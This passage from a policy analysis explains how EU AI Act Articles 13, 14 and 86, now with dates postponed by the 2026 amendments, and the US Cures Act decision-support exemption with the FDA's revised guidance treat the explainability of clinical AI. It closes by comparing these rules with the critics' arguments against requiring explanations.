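The 2026 amendments left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 unchanged but postponed Articles 13 and 14. These two now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, according to the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the high-risk category, with the later date.

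Article 86's status is less certain. The Austrian social ministry's guide, *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the amendments did not change that. But they did delay the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now start to apply in December 2027. A hospital could therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, as Article 86 requires.

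The Act will also not apply to systems already on the market at the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 because product law already gives equal protection. The duties for medical devices could therefore change before they apply.

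### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional's decisions and allow the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs cannot qualify, even if it provides clear explanations.

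In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, such as missing or unusual values. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but kept the condition about independent review. Software for urgent decisions will generally not qualify, because clinicians have no time for that review.

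This rule requires a reviewable basis for individual recommendations, which could be a clinical guideline and the patient's test results. It does not require a SHAP chart or an account of the model's internal calculations. The requirement applies only to software that claims the exemption, so a developer can still sell a black box if it meets the FDA's requirements for medical devices.

| Rule | Does it require an explanation of each prediction? | When it applies |
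|---|---|---|
| EU Article 13 | No clear requirement; hospitals must be able to interpret the output | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (medical devices) |
| EU Article 14 | No; overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Same dates |
| EU Article 86 | No; it requires an explanation of the decision and the AI's role | August 2026 on paper, but doubtful before December 2027 |
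| US exemption | Partly; clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation | Since 2016, with guidance revised in 2026 |

### How the rules compare with the critics' warning

Ghassemi and colleagues warned against requiring explainability for clinical use. Khanna and colleagues overstate current law when they describe the AI Act as mandating explanations and the FDA as requiring interpretability. Much of what Article 13 of the AI Act requires, such as accuracy figures and known limitations, is information that the critics themselves want hospitals to have.

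The US exemption fits their argument less well. A black box classed as a device must meet the FDA's requirements, while exempt software can reach hospitals without the agency reviewing any evidence of its accuracy. In effect, the ability to review a recommendation replaces official testing. The guidance recommends that developers describe their validation results, but it is not binding.

The exemption may be reasonable for a program that applies a published dosing rule, because a pharmacist can repeat the calculation. It is riskier if a language model writes a rationale for each diagnosis. The rationale might appear to give clinicians a basis to review, but the experiments with medical students and lay people suggest it could also make clinicians rely more on the recommendation, which the exemption is meant to avoid.
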